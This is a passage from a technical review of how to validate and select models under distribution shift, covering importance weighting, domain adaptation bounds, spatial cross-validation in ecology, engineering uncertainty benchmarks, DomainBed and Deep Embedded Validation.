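Even an unbiased score can be too low most of the time. In the camera example with only ten validation images, there is a 35% chance that none of them shows the road at night. The weighted scores of A and B are then 0.33 and 0.83 instead of 6.6 and 2.85, and the user picks A. In another quarter of samples, two or more images show the road at night, and the score of A is about 13 or higher. The overestimates and underestimates cancel on average over many samples, but this does not help a user who has only one.

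Kouw and Loog (2018), in *Effects of sampling skewness of the importance-weighted risk estimator on model selection*, measured the skewness of the importance-weighted risk estimate in a problem with one normally distributed input, whose standard deviation was 0.75 in the source and 1 in the target. They drew 10,000 validation sets at each of several sizes. With two cases per set, about twice as many sets underestimated the target risk as overestimated it, but the overestimates were larger. Someone using these estimates to choose the strength of regularization (a penalty that restrains the model) would therefore make it too strong in most samples and far too weak in the rest. With 32 cases per set, the asymmetry had almost disappeared. The skew reverses if the source is wider than the target. Kouw and Loog expect problems with more input variables to need more validation data, but they did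 not test any such problems.

Kouw, Krijthe and Loog (2019), in *Robust Importance-Weighted Cross-Validation Under Sample Selection Bias*, reduce the noise with a control variate, a quantity that moves together with the score and whose true average is known. The weights themselves can play this part, because their average over the source is always 1. If a sample happens to have an average weight of 1.3, it contains too many cases of the kind that the target favours, and its score needs an adjustment. The corrected score is

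(1/n) Σ_i [w_i·ℓ_i − β(w_i − 1)]

where β is the covariance of w·ℓ and w divided by the variance of w. With the ideal β, the variance shrinks by the factor 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between weighted losses and weights.

Suppose A's squared error were 1 on every day image and 9 on every night image. A sample of 200 with 15 night images would give A a weighted score of 5.03, and a sample with 25 night images would give it 8.17. With β = 9.4, the corrected score is 6.6 in both cases. Real errors also vary within each condition, and the correction does not remove that noise. If β has to be estimated from a sample with no night images, the correction does nothing, because all the weights are equal.

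In a synthetic test with 50 labelled source cases, Kouw and colleagues found almost no difference on average between the plain and corrected versions over 100,000 repetitions. In the tenth of repetitions where the weights varied most, only the plain version chose much worse settings. On a data set about ozone levels, the corrected version was better throughout. So the correction mainly protects against unlucky samples, and it adds almost no computation.

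### When only some outcomes are on record

Many institutions learn the outcome only for people they selected themselves. A bank sees repayment by the borrowers it approved, and a hospital sees test results for patients whom a doctor sent for a test. Validation data of this kind differ from the target twice over. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, treat both differences together. Let D be 1 if a source case has a recorded outcome and 0 if not, and let π(x) be the probability of a record at input x. Then

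R_T(f) = E_S[w(X) · (D/π(X)) · ℓ(f(X), Y)]

The first factor corrects for the shift to the target distribution, and the second corrects for the selection of which outcomes are recorded. The formula requires four assumptions: covariate shift, a bounded importance weight, some chance of a recorded outcome at every input, and selection that depends only on the inputs the user can see. The user cannot check the first or last assumption with the available data. The last one fails, for example, when a doctor orders tests for patients who look ill in ways that the hospital's records do not capture.

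Suppose staff had labelled all the day images but only half of the night images. Each labelled night image would need a weight of 7 × 2 = 14, and the effective size of a 200-image validation sample would fall from 40 to about 20.

Ulichney and Coston's estimator depends less on the weights than the formula does. It fits a model of the predictor's loss to the labelled source cases, averages the predicted loss over unlabelled target inputs, and uses the weighted source cases only to correct the model's errors. Such estimators converge to the true target risk if either the loss model or the weights are correct. In tests on eICU, a database of intensive-care records, the estimator tracked that risk more closely than methods that correct for only one of the two problems.

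### What no weighting can recover

All of these corrections use losses observed on the source. If the source covers only part of the target, the weighted score measures performance only on that part, with no sign that the rest is missing. Under conditional shift, the score reflects the old relation between input and outcome, even if the weights are correct.

Theorists have therefore asked how large the target risk can be in general. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) gives the best-known answer for classification with 0–1 loss, and the proof is short. Let h be the candidate in question, let h* be the candidate with the lowest sum of source and target error, and let λ be that sum. Let D be the largest difference, over all pairs of candidates, between the pair's disagreement rates on the source and on the target.

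1. Wherever h is wrong on the target, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree. So R_T(h) ≤ R_T(h*) + (rate of disagreement on the target).
2. By the definition of D, the rate of disagreement on the target is at most the rate on the source plus D.
3. Wherever h and h* disagree on the source, at least one of them is wrong. So the rate of disagreement on the source is at most R_S(h) + R_S(h*).

Together these steps give

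R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + D + λ

Unlabelled data are enough to estimate D. Suppose the camera only has to report whether a car is present, and two classifiers disagree on 4% of source images and 30% of target images. Then D is at least 0.26. Estimating the last term, λ, requires target labels, and λ is small only if some single candidate has low error on both source and target data.

The bound gives no guidance beyond source validation for choosing among fixed candidates. D and λ are the same for every candidate, so the one with the lowest bound is the one with the lowest source error. The bound can still help compare whole sets of candidates, or ways of representing the inputs, because D and λ differ between them.

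A cruder form of the bound replaces D with the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. Tian (2024) shows in lecture slides that the predictor that does best on the source sample has an excess error on the target of at most a sampling term, plus twice the average change in the relation of outcome to input, plus twice the total variation distance. For the camera, that distance is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, so the last term alone is 1.2. The bound is uninformative here because no error rate can exceed 1.

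### Impossibility results and ways around them

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) examines which assumptions would let any method do better than these bounds, using the same labelled source cases and unlabelled target cases. It considers three: the two input distributions are close, some single candidate has a low error on both, and the shift is a covariate shift. Covariate shift, the assumption practitioners make most often, is not enough even when combined with one of the other two. The theorems also show that reweighting can greatly improve the result on one problem and badly damage it on another, even when the two problems look identical to the learner.

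A simple construction shows how this can happen even though the weights are bounded. There are a million possible inputs, half with label 1 and half with label 0, in no pattern. The source draws from all of them equally. The target draws either only from the inputs with label 1 or only from those with label 0. One candidate always predicts 1 and the other always predicts 0, so one is perfect on the target and the other is always wrong. This is covariate shift, and no weight exceeds 2. The candidates disagree on every input under both distributions, so D is 0. But each candidate is wrong on half of the source, and λ is 0.5.

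The user can tell the two targets apart only if an unlabelled target input also appears among the labelled source inputs. With 100 cases of each kind, the chance of a match is about 1%, so the choice is almost a random guess. With 1,000 of each, the chance is 63%. For 100 million possible inputs, the user would need 10,000 of each for the same 63% chance. Ben-David and Urner proved more generally, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, that the number of cases needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even if a small set of candidates contains a perfect one for the target.

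The right method depends on which assumption the user can defend. If the distributions are close in the sense of D and one candidate does well on both, the bound R_S(h) + D + λ is small and source validation is safe. If the weights are known and d₂ is moderate, weighted validation works, since the weights supply the information missing from the construction. Ben-David and Urner also describe settings in which the learner needs many cases, but most can be unlabelled target cases, which are usually easy to collect. The learner then needs only as many labelled source cases as in ordinary learning. Target labels help most, and in the construction a single labelled target case identifies the perfect candidate.

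Another possible assumption is smoothness, meaning that similar inputs have similar outcomes. The construction rules this out by assigning labels at random. When smoothness holds, a source case can inform predictions for nearby target inputs that never appear in the source.

### Ensemble size under severe covariate shift

Once smoothness is assumed, the remaining difficulty is that the source may have few cases near the inputs that matter. Clemens-Sewall and O'Reilly (2026), in *Ensembles of Random Partition-Based Models under Covariate Shift*, proved a result about how many ensemble members are needed in this situation. In a random forest, each of many decision trees divides the inputs into cells and predicts the average outcome of the training cases in the new input's cell. The paper's models are similar, but their cells are drawn at random without looking at the training data. The ensemble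 pools the cases that share a cell with the new input in any of its M partitions, counting each case once for every partition in which it does so.

Their main example has one input between 0 and 1. The target is spread evenly over this range, while the source has density (α + 1)x^α, which is very low near 0. For α = 2, a tenth of the target lies below 0.1 but only a thousandth of the source does. On average, only one of 1,000 training cases falls in that region.

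A single random cell near 0 is often too small to contain more than one training case, and then its prediction is mostly noise. Different partitions draw different cells around the same input, so the union of these cells is larger than any one of them and contains more cases. Clemens-Sewall and O'Reilly measure the difficulty by the average, over target inputs, of 1 divided by the source probability of that union. They prove that this average, which enters their error bound, is infinite when M ≤ α. When M ≥ α + 2, the ensemble's error shrinks at the best rate any method can achieve, n^(−2β/(2β+α)), where β measures smoothness and is at most 1.

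| Shift severity α | Members that suffice | Best rate for β = 1 | Data needed to cut the error tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | n^(−1/2) | 100 times as much |
| 5 | 7 | n^(−2/7) | about 3,200 times as much |

So the required ensemble grows with the severity of the shift, but it remains small compared with random forests, which often have hundreds of trees. The table also shows that the ensemble reaches only the best rate that the source data allow, and that this rate still falls as the shift becomes more severe.

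For small ensembles, with M ≤ α, the infinite value means that this way of bounding the error fails, not that the predictions do. The error bound itself caps the quantity at n, so it stays finite. Neither result applies when M = α + 1. Adding members beyond the minimum does not improve the bound, because the bias term grows with a power of log M and the noise term also grows with M.

The theorem covers random partitions chosen without using the data, smooth relations between inputs and outcome, and covariate shift in which the source covers every target input. The example has a single input variable. Ordinary random forests use the outcomes to choose their cells, and ensembles of neural networks do not average over cells. For these methods, the theorem offers only a possible explanation of why averaging might help under shift, which is that the members' predictions depend on different neighbourhoods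 of the same sparse data.

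## Experiments that re-split existing data to imitate a new environment

Researchers with labelled data from several places or periods can create a distribution shift by choosing which data to hold out. With a year of roadside images, they could train the candidates on March to September, treat October to December as the new environment, and check whether the candidate that scores best on held-out images from the training months also does best on the darker autumn ones. The labels already exist, so the experiment requires only computing time. Blocked cross-validation repeats this with each region, period or group held out in turn.

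### Why random folds can flatter a model

Roberts, Bahn and colleagues (2017), in *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure*, describe a lizard that spread through an archipelago from a single island. Neighbouring islands have similar numbers of lizards and similar climates, so a model that predicts their numbers from climate can use climate as a stand-in for location, even if climate has no effect on the lizard. With random folds, the model scores well because most held-out islands have neighbours in the training data, but it could fail completely in another archipelago.

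Random folds can also give overly optimistic scores when the data contain repeated measurements of the same individuals. Roberts and colleagues used satellite positions of 43 female elk in Alberta to predict which habitats elk choose. The model scored very well when random folds split each animal's positions between training and test data. When the folds held out whole animals, its scores were lower on average and varied much more from fold to fold.

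Roberts and colleagues simulated 100 landscapes with known rules and tested each model on the 99 it was not fitted to. Random folds underestimated the error on those landscapes, and spatial blocks gave much closer estimates. The blocks had to be considerably larger than the distance over which the model's errors were correlated.

### A dispute over forest maps

*Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models* (Ploton, Mortier and colleagues, 2020) applied spatial folds to a map of forest biomass, the mass of living trees per hectare. The data covered 11.8 million trees in five central African countries, grouped into about 60,000 squares of one square kilometre. A random forest predicted the biomass of each square from 36 satellite, climate and terrain variables. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in biomass that the predictions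 account for.

| Test | R² | Root mean squared error (tonnes per hectare) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten random folds | 0.53 | 56.5 |
| 44 regional folds | 0.14 | 77.5 |
| Always predicting the training average | – | 82 |

Ploton and colleagues then tested 1,000 squares one at a time, deleting all training squares within a certain radius of each one. R² was 0.50 with no deletion, about 0.15 when the nearest training square was 50 km away, and close to zero beyond 100 km. A model using only each square's coordinates did just as well as the one using 36 variables, so those variables provided little information beyond location.

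Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) objected in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy* that spatial folds test only squares far from the training data, while a map's accuracy is its average error over all its squares, including the many close to training plots. They argue for drawing new test locations at random from the whole map, so that the proportion close to training plots is about the same as in the map as a whole.

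One study tested random and spatial cross-validation on a region of the Amazon, treating an existing biomass map as the truth so that any model's real error could be computed. It drew 500 training samples of 500 squares for each of three sampling plans. Random folds gave nearly unbiased error estimates when the training squares were spread over the region, but were too optimistic when the squares were clustered. Spatial folds, which used the code and rules of Ploton and colleagues, were too pessimistic in every case.

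Each side is right about a particular target. Spatial folds suit a user who wants to know the biomass of forest far from any inventory plot, while random folds suit a map whose training plots are spread evenly over it. The African inventory fits neither description, because its plots form dense clusters with large gaps between them. Wadoux and colleagues' own results show that random folds are too optimistic for such data, so 0.53 overstates the accuracy of the whole map. The regional folds probably understate it, since they don't measure how well the model does close to the plots. If half of the map lay next to a plot and half lay more than 100 km away, its root mean squared error would be about 70 tonnes per hectare, between the 56.5 from the random folds and the 82 of a model with no predictive skill.

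### Matching the folds to the place of use

Cross-validation folds can be designed around the locations where the model will make predictions. Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*, measure the distance from every location on the map to its nearest training point. They choose folds so that held-out points lie at similar distances from their nearest remaining training points. The folds are nearly random when the map is evenly sampled and further apart when the sample is clustered.

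They repeated the Amazon simulation and added a case in which all the training points lie outside the mapped region:

| Training points | Random folds | Spatial blocks | Matched folds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread over the map | about right | too pessimistic | about right |
| Clustered on the map | too optimistic | too pessimistic, or about right in some simulations | about right |
| In another region | too optimistic | too optimistic | too optimistic |

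In the last row, even folds separated by large distances were too easy, because the new region had combinations of climate and vegetation that the training region lacked. No split of the training data could reproduce them. Linnenbrink and colleagues recommend restricting both the map and its reported accuracy to places whose inputs resemble the training data.

Brenning and Suesse (2026), in *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction*, reweight the held-out losses instead of redesigning the folds. They use a form of importance weighting that treats the distance to the nearest training point as an additional input. They also delete training points within a range of radii around each held-out point, so that there are enough cases at every distance. In simulations with three sampling plans and two kinds of model, only the weighted scores computed this way were nearly unbiased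 in every setting.

In the real example, ordinary cross-validation probably overestimated the error. Half of Germany's 503 nitrogen dioxide monitoring stations are in the most densely populated 2% of the country. Pollution is harder to predict in cities, where a linear model's errors had three times the variance they had in the countryside. Because most of the map is rural, weighting reduced the estimated error by 15–35%. No independent sample exists to confirm the lower estimate, and the weights were so unequal that the effective sample size was only 63.

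### Does the choice of folds change the choice of model?

A bias that is the same for every candidate leaves their order unchanged. In *A comparison between geostatistical and machine learning models for spatio-temporal prediction* (2025), which maps fine-particle air pollution, spatial folds raised the error of every model but kept their ranking. *Spatial Dependence in the Self-Response* (2026) compares three regression models that predict the share of census forms not returned in each district. With random folds, the two best models had errors of 3.90 and 3.92 percentage points. Spatial folds reversed their order, with errors of 5.09 and 5.05. The choice between them hardly matters, but random folds would understate the error in an unsampled region by more than a point.

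Random folds lead to poor choices when the candidates differ in how well they can exploit similarities between neighbours. Roberts and colleagues simulated the body mass of 50 related species as a three-parameter curve of latitude, then compared several methods for choosing among eight curves of increasing complexity. Cross-validation with random folds picked the right curve in only 12–18% of the simulations, and usually chose one that was too complex. Holding out whole branches of the family tree worked much better. A regression that modelled the family relationships directly picked the right curve most often, in 60% of the simulations.

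After blocked cross-validation, the user can retrain the chosen model on all the data, as usual. Roberts and colleagues also suggest keeping the fold models and averaging their predictions. This ensemble uses the models that were tested, though each was trained on only part of the data.

### Seven engineering datasets at three levels of shift

In all these studies, the severity of the shift depends on the particular map and sample. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) set the severity deliberately in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*. For each of seven public datasets, they chose a variable, such as temperature or ship speed, for which an engineer might have to use a model outside the range of its training data.

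| Prediction | Source | Target under hard shift | Growth in typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output of a power plant | coolest 75% of hours | hottest 25% | 1.4 times |
| Remaining life of jet engines | one kind of fault | engines that may have a second kind | 1.4 times |
| Carbon monoxide from a cheap sensor | before December 2004 | December 2004 onwards | 2 times |
| Strength of concrete | up to 28 days old | older | 3.6 times |
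| Heating load of buildings | glazing up to 25% | glazing of 40% | 5.6 times |
| Wear of a ship's gas turbine | up to 21 knots | 24–27 knots | 14 times |
| Water resistance of yachts | lower speeds | higher speeds | 70 times |

Each dataset has three levels of shift. The first has no shift, and the test set is a random 30% of the source. At the second, mild level, source and target overlap but in different proportions. A case one standard deviation above average on the shift variable has an 18% chance of being in the source, and a case one standard deviation below has an 82% chance. The engine data use a different rule, in which the source includes a fifth of the engines from the target group. The third level is the hard shift in the table. In five of the datasets, the target lies entirely outside the range of the source. In the engine and sensor data, the inputs overlap, but the relation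 between inputs and outcome changes.

The predictors return intervals as well as single values. An interval's coverage is the share of test cases in which it contains the true value, which should be 95% for a 95% interval. Lawal and colleagues compared twelve methods over five random repetitions, choosing every setting on source data alone. Four of the methods are conformal, meaning they measure a model's errors on held-out source cases and set the margin so that the interval would have covered 95% of those cases. The table shows average coverage for six of the twelve methods.

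| Method | No shift | Mild shift | Hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees that predict a normal distribution | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| Random forest that predicts quantiles | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.55 |
| Ensemble of five neural networks | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| Gaussian process | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Gaussian process with conformal margins | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Weighted conformal method, on the cases it answers | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

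Without shift, every conformal method had coverage of at least 0.946 on every dataset. Under hard shift, the eleven methods that always give an interval had average coverage between 0.40 and 0.75. Averages also hid failures under mild shift, where most methods' coverage was 0.05 to 0.10 lower in their worst subgroup than overall. For three of the datasets, the subgroups are ranges of the shift variable itself.

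No method had the best interval score on more than two datasets, and a statistical test detected no systematic difference between them under hard shift. With only seven datasets, the test had little power, so a difference may still exist. The kind of shift mattered more than the method. Average coverage over the eleven methods was 0.46 when the target lay outside the source range and 0.81 when the relation changed.

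The two kinds of ensemble failed in different ways. A decision tree returns the same value for every input beyond its last split, so an average of hundreds of trees is also constant there. For buildings with 40% glazing, the random forest predicted a heating load of 22.8 kWh per square metre, the value it had learned for 25% glazing. The true average was 25.4, and the forest's intervals covered 2% of cases. The five neural networks continued the trend and predicted 24.5. Across all the datasets, the networks tended to disagree more on cases where their average was further off, with a median rank correlation of 0.65, but they disagreed too little for their intervals to include the true values. Their average prediction also had one of the largest errors under hard shift, at 36% of the outcome's range, against about 18% for the best tree methods.

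The engine records, like the elk positions, contain many measurements of each individual. When Lawal and colleagues set the conformal margins on randomly chosen rows instead of whole engines, the margins were too narrow even without a shift. For the simplest conformal method, coverage of new engines fell from 0.96 to 0.90 overall, and from 0.90 to 0.78 in the worst band of remaining life.

### Declining to answer

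The weighted conformal method gives each held-out source case its importance weight, and its margin must cover 95% of the total weight. The total includes the new case, whose error is unknown. If the new case carries more than 5% of the weight, no finite margin is enough, so the method abstains and gives no interval.

Under hard shift it abstained on 85% of cases on average, and on 98% in the five datasets where the target lay outside the source range. Its coverage on the cases it answered stayed near 95%, except on concrete, where it answered about eight cases per repetition and covered only 67% of them. It answered 63% of the engine cases, with 97% coverage, and 32% of the sensor cases, with 95% coverage. Coverage on these two datasets was not guaranteed, because both involve conditional shift.

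Abstention can also leave many cases unanswered when the shift is mild. The method declined 76% of the yacht cases and 54% of the building cases, because reweighting left it with the equivalent of only 7 and 12 source cases to set its margins. Better weights would not have helped, since using the exact weights on the six datasets where Lawal and colleagues knew them raised the abstention rate from 26% to 28%. An engineer needs another plan for the unanswered cases, such as a safety margin or a new measurement.

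### Tuning on the source

Lawal and colleagues also tested how well source validation works for choosing settings. For each method they tried several settings, usually eight including the default, and kept the one with the best score on held-out source data. The score is the width of the interval plus a penalty of 40 times the distance by which the true value falls outside it. They checked whether improvement on source validation predicted improvement on the test set. Eight methods, seven datasets and five repetitions gave 280 comparisons at each level.

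| Level of shift | Rank correlation between validation gain and test gain | Tuned settings beat the default |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 59% |
| Mild | 0.40 | 58% |
| Hard | 0.04 | 49% |

Tuning on the source was thus modestly useful without shift and under mild shift, and no better than chance under hard shift. It typically did little harm either, since the median change was about zero, but individual results could change a great deal. The main setting of the Gaussian process is the kernel, which determines how quickly the similarity between two cases falls as they move apart. With conformal margins, the kernels chosen by source validation cut coverage from 1.00 to 0.54 on the turbine data and raised it from 0.25 to 0.72 on the building data. The full coverage on the turbine data had been worth little, because without conformal margins the default kernel gave intervals twice as wide as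 the whole range of the outcome.

These correlations concern settings within one method, and the 280 comparisons come from only seven datasets. The validation data also came from the same part of the source as the training data. Lawal and colleagues did not test whether holding out the part of the source closest to the target for validation, such as its hottest hours, would have led to better settings.

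### Validation sets that differ as much as possible

Napoli and White (2025), in *Clustering-Based Validation Splits for Model Selection under Domain Shift*, tested a related method on image and sound classifiers. They split the source data to make the validation set as different as possible from the training set, then chose settings by accuracy on the validation set. The method needs no record of which hospital or camera each case came from.

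They measure the difference between the two sets by the distance between their average features, where the features are the numbers a network computes from an input just before classifying it. For n cases divided into n_T for training and n_V for validation,

‖μ_T − μ_V‖² = n/(n_T·n_V) · (S − S_T − S_V)

Here μ_T and μ_V are the average features of the two sets, and S, S_T and S_V are the sums of squared distances from the average within the whole source, the training set and the validation set. Since the sizes and S are fixed, the distance between the averages is largest when S_T + S_V is smallest, and k-means, a standard clustering method, minimizes this sum when run with two clusters. Napoli and White also require both sets to contain the same mix of classes, since otherwise the algorithm might put all the tumours in one set. They also tried a version that measures distances with a Gaussian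 kernel.

The experiments used 5,160 models trained on six datasets, including tumour images from different hospitals, animal photographs from different camera traps, and underwater recordings of humpback whales. The last column of the table rescales the scores on each dataset so that a random split scores 0 and oracle selection scores 100.

| Validation set | Average target accuracy | Share of the gap to oracle selection closed |
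|---|---|---|
| Random part of the source | 74.7% | 0% |
| Clustering, plain distances | 77.7% | 55% |
| Clustering, Gaussian kernel | 77.0% | 47% |
| Labelled target data (oracle selection) | 80.1% | 100% |

The gain from clustering varied by dataset. On the camera traps, clustering with plain distances raised accuracy from 38.7% to 43.0%, while oracle selection reached 45.8%. On the whale recordings, it raised accuracy from 76.4% to 78.0%, which closed less than a fifth of the gap to oracle selection. The clustered splits also did better than holding out one whole hospital or camera, but the difference could be due to chance.

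A different split changes the training set as well as the validation set, so the gain might have come from better training. To check this, Napoli and White trained models on the clustered training sets and used oracle selection to choose the settings every time. Average accuracy was 80.4% and 80.2% with the clustered training sets, against 80.1% with random ones. The training sets made almost no difference, so the gain in the table came from choosing better settings.

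Napoli and White deliberately picked datasets and training methods for which oracle selection beat a random split by a wide margin. Users might therefore hope for the average gain of two to three points when better selection can help a lot. Five of the six datasets used the same small network, and larger models may behave differently. A random split is the better choice if the target resembles the source.

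### Shifts that the data do not contain

A validation set can differ from the training set in ways that the target environment does not. In the roadside example, clustering might hold out mostly night images. Predictor B would do better on them, but if the next camera films only by day, A is the better choice.

Averaging over blocked folds has a similar weakness. Suppose an ecologist wants to predict where a tree will grow in a warmer climate and holds out one climate zone at a time. Holding out the warmest zone imitates the future, but holding out the coldest tests extrapolation to colder climates. Roberts and colleagues note that the more closely one fold resembles the target, the less the others do, so that fold's score may be more informative than the average.

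Re-splitting can reveal changes in the relation between inputs and outcome only if the data already contain them. When Roberts and colleagues predicted the range of Douglas fir in North America, accuracy kept falling at distances far beyond the 220 km over which the model's errors were correlated. Differences in climate explained only part of the fall. The researchers suspect that competitors, diseases and local adaptation differ between regions. Blocked folds can reveal such differences, but not the effect of a disease that has not yet arrived.

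The sensor data of Lawal and colleagues show the same problem over time. Four methods covered 93–97% of cases on held-out hours from before December 2004. From December to March, monthly coverage was only 69–74% for the Gaussian process and 86–93% for one of the conformal methods. The record began in March 2004, so on 1 December there was no earlier winter to hold out.

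## Benchmarks of selection rules that see no labels from the target

The results of a re-splitting experiment depend on the dataset, the candidates and how the data are split, so results from different research groups are hard to compare. A benchmark fixes these choices in advance and applies several selection rules to the same candidates. The benchmarks in this section test rules that use no target labels, and the researchers use those labels only afterwards, to measure how good the selected candidate is.

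### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz released DomainBed in 2020. It contains seven collections of labelled images, each from several environments, such as wildlife cameras at different locations. The benchmark holds out one environment as the target, trains classifiers on the others, and repeats this with every environment in turn. Many later studies follow this procedure.

The first version compared nine training algorithms. One is plain training, which minimises the average loss over all source images. The other eight change training in ways that should help in new environments, for instance by pushing the network to compute similar features for images from different environments. For every algorithm and target, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz drew 20 random combinations of settings such as the learning rate. They ran the whole study three times with fresh random choices, which required training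 45,900 networks.

They then selected among the 20 configurations using source validation, leave-one-domain-out cross-validation (which leaves out one whole source environment at a time) and oracle selection. Source validation and oracle selection each used a held-out fifth of the images. The table shows the target accuracy of plain training, in percent.

| Dataset | What differs between environments | Source validation | Leave one domain out | Oracle selection |
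|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | how the colour of a digit relates to its label | 52.0 | 34.2 | 58.5 |
| Rotated MNIST | angle of the digits | 98.0 | 98.0 | 98.1 |
| VLCS | photo collection | 77.4 | 76.8 | 77.8 |
| PACS | photos, paintings, cartoons, sketches | 85.7 | 83.3 | 87.1 |
| Office-Home | style of picture | 67.5 | 67.3 | 67.1 |
| Terra Incognita | location of the wildlife camera | 47.2 | 46.2 | 52.7 |
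| DomainNet | style of picture | 41.2 | 40.8 | 41.6 |
| Average | | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |

Under each selection rule, none of the eight special algorithms beat plain training by more than one point on average, and the choice of rule made a difference of more than one point.

The 2021 conference version covers fourteen algorithms and 58,000 networks. Its averages for plain training are slightly lower, at 66.6%, 63.2% and 68.7%, but the selection rules rank in the same order. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeat that no algorithm beats plain training by more than a point, although in their own results with leave-one-domain-out selection, the CORAL algorithm averages 65.0% against 63.2% for plain training. They found no statistically significant improvement.

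### Why one dataset decides the comparison

Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation surprisingly comes last, even though it is the rule that imitates a move to a new environment. Most of its deficit comes from Colored MNIST, where it trails source validation by 17.8 points. That gap accounts for 2.5 of the 3.2 points between the two rules' averages over seven datasets. On the other six datasets, source validation averages 69.5% and leave-one-domain-out averages 68.7%. In the 2021 version, Colored MNIST accounts for 2.1 of the 3.4 points.

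In the other datasets, the environment changes what the images look like but probably not which label is right for an image. Colored MNIST has a conditional shift. The task is to decide whether a handwritten digit is below five. A quarter of the labels were flipped at random, so the digit's shape predicts the label correctly only 75% of the time. The digits were then coloured so that colour agrees with the label in 90% of the images in one environment, 80% in another and 10% in the third.

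Suppose the target is the environment where colour agrees with the label 90% of the time, and the sources are the 80% and 10% environments. In the two sources together, colour agrees with the label 45% of the time, so source validation favours networks that use shape, and these get about 75% on the target. Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation first trains on the 80% environment alone, where colour is the best cue, and tests on the 10% environment, where colour is nearly always wrong. Then it trains on the 10% environment, where a network learns the reverse rule, and tests on the 80% environment. A configuration that learns well scores about 10% in the first test and 20% in the second. A configuration that learns almost nothing scores 50% in both, so the method selects it, and its accuracy on the target is also about 50%.

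| Target environment | Source validation: favoured networks | Target accuracy | Leave one domain out: favoured networks | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour agrees 90% | use shape | 75% | learn almost nothing | 50% |
| Colour agrees 80% | use shape | 75% | learn almost nothing | 50% |
| Colour agrees 10% | use colour | 10% | use colour | 10% |
| Average | | 53% | | 37% |

These idealised figures are close to the 52.0% and 34.2% that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz measured, so the mechanism probably accounts for most of the difference. Leaving out whole environments works only if the rule that holds in the target can still be learned from the remaining ones. When there are two source environments and they contradict each other, this method penalises any configuration that learns from one of them.

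Oracle selection's advantage also comes mostly from two datasets. It beats source validation by roughly 2 points on average, and Colored MNIST and Terra Incognita account for about 1.7 of them. PACS adds 0.2, and on the other four datasets the two rules are within half a point of each other. A better selection rule would gain almost nothing on problems like those four, at least with this pool of candidates, but it could gain five points for a user with wildlife cameras at new locations.

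### What the target scores measure

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* that information about the target leaks into DomainBed in two ways. The first is pre-training. For all but the two digit datasets, DomainBed starts from a network already trained to classify ImageNet photographs, and some of the supposedly unseen environments consist of similar photographs.

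They tested this by comparing retraining only the last layer of the network, which leaves the pre-trained features unchanged, with retraining everything. On Office-Home, retraining the last layer gave 67.9% on the target and retraining everything gave 65.5%. On PACS, the two were about equal with photographs as the target (97.7% and 97.4%), but with sketches as the target, retraining the last layer gave only 45.9%, against 77.1% for retraining everything. When they started from a network pre-trained on ImageNet images without labels, retraining everything was also better on Office-Home (57.3% against 43.4%).

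On photograph-like targets, much of the accuracy comes from ImageNet pre-training rather than the source environments. A selection rule could therefore score well on them just by favouring configurations that change the pre-trained network least. Yu and colleagues recommend starting from random weights or from weights pre-trained without labels.

The second leak is through oracle selection, because even researchers who report only source validation may have used target scores to narrow the range of settings beforehand. Yu and colleagues propose testing each trained network on several targets, which makes it harder to tune the settings to any one of them. On four groups of three environments, oracle selection with a separate choice for each target beat source validation by 0.07 to 1.26 points. When the same choice was used for all three targets, the gain shrank by 35% to 79%.

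The relevant gain depends on the user. A hospital that needs a classifier for its own scanner can use a configuration that suits only that scanner, so the larger gain indicates how much target labels would help. A company that ships one model to many hospitals should expect the smaller gain.

### Deep Embedded Validation

DomainBed assumes that no target data is available. Users often do have unlabelled target inputs, which they can use for both training and selection. Unsupervised domain adaptation trains on labelled source data and unlabelled target data. It adds hyperparameters, such as how strongly to align the source and target features, and validation on source data may be a poor way to choose them.

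A user with unlabelled target inputs could apply importance weighting, but the weights are hard to estimate for images and can vary enormously. *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2019) proposed Deep Embedded Validation (DEV), which scores each candidate using weights computed from that candidate's own learned features.

1. Run the candidate on the source training images, the source validation images and the unlabelled target images, and record the features it computes just before its final prediction.
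2. Train a small classifier to tell source training features from target features.
3. Give each source validation image the weight w = (n_S/n_T) · P(target | features)/P(source | features), where n_S and n_T are the numbers of source and target images the small classifier learned from.
4. Multiply each validation loss by its weight, average the results, and apply the control-variate correction that Kouw and colleagues also use.

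The rule selects the candidate with the lowest score. You et al. reason that adaptation brings source and target features closer together, so the weights vary less than weights computed on raw images. Overlap between source and target is also more plausible for features than for raw images.

The tests of DEV covered several adaptation algorithms, each with five learning rates and several values of other settings. The table gives average target accuracy in percent, with weighting on general pre-trained features representing ordinary importance weighting.

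| Task | Source validation | Weights from pre-trained features | DEV | Oracle selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic to real images (VisDA) | 66.4 | 54.7 | 72.4 | 72.6 |
| Office photographs (Office-31) | 82.6 | 83.7 | 87.8 | 88.2 |
| Digits | 85.2 | – | 94.2 | 94.5 |

On these tasks, DEV was almost as good as having target labels. On VisDA, the control variate contributed 2.2 points of the gain.

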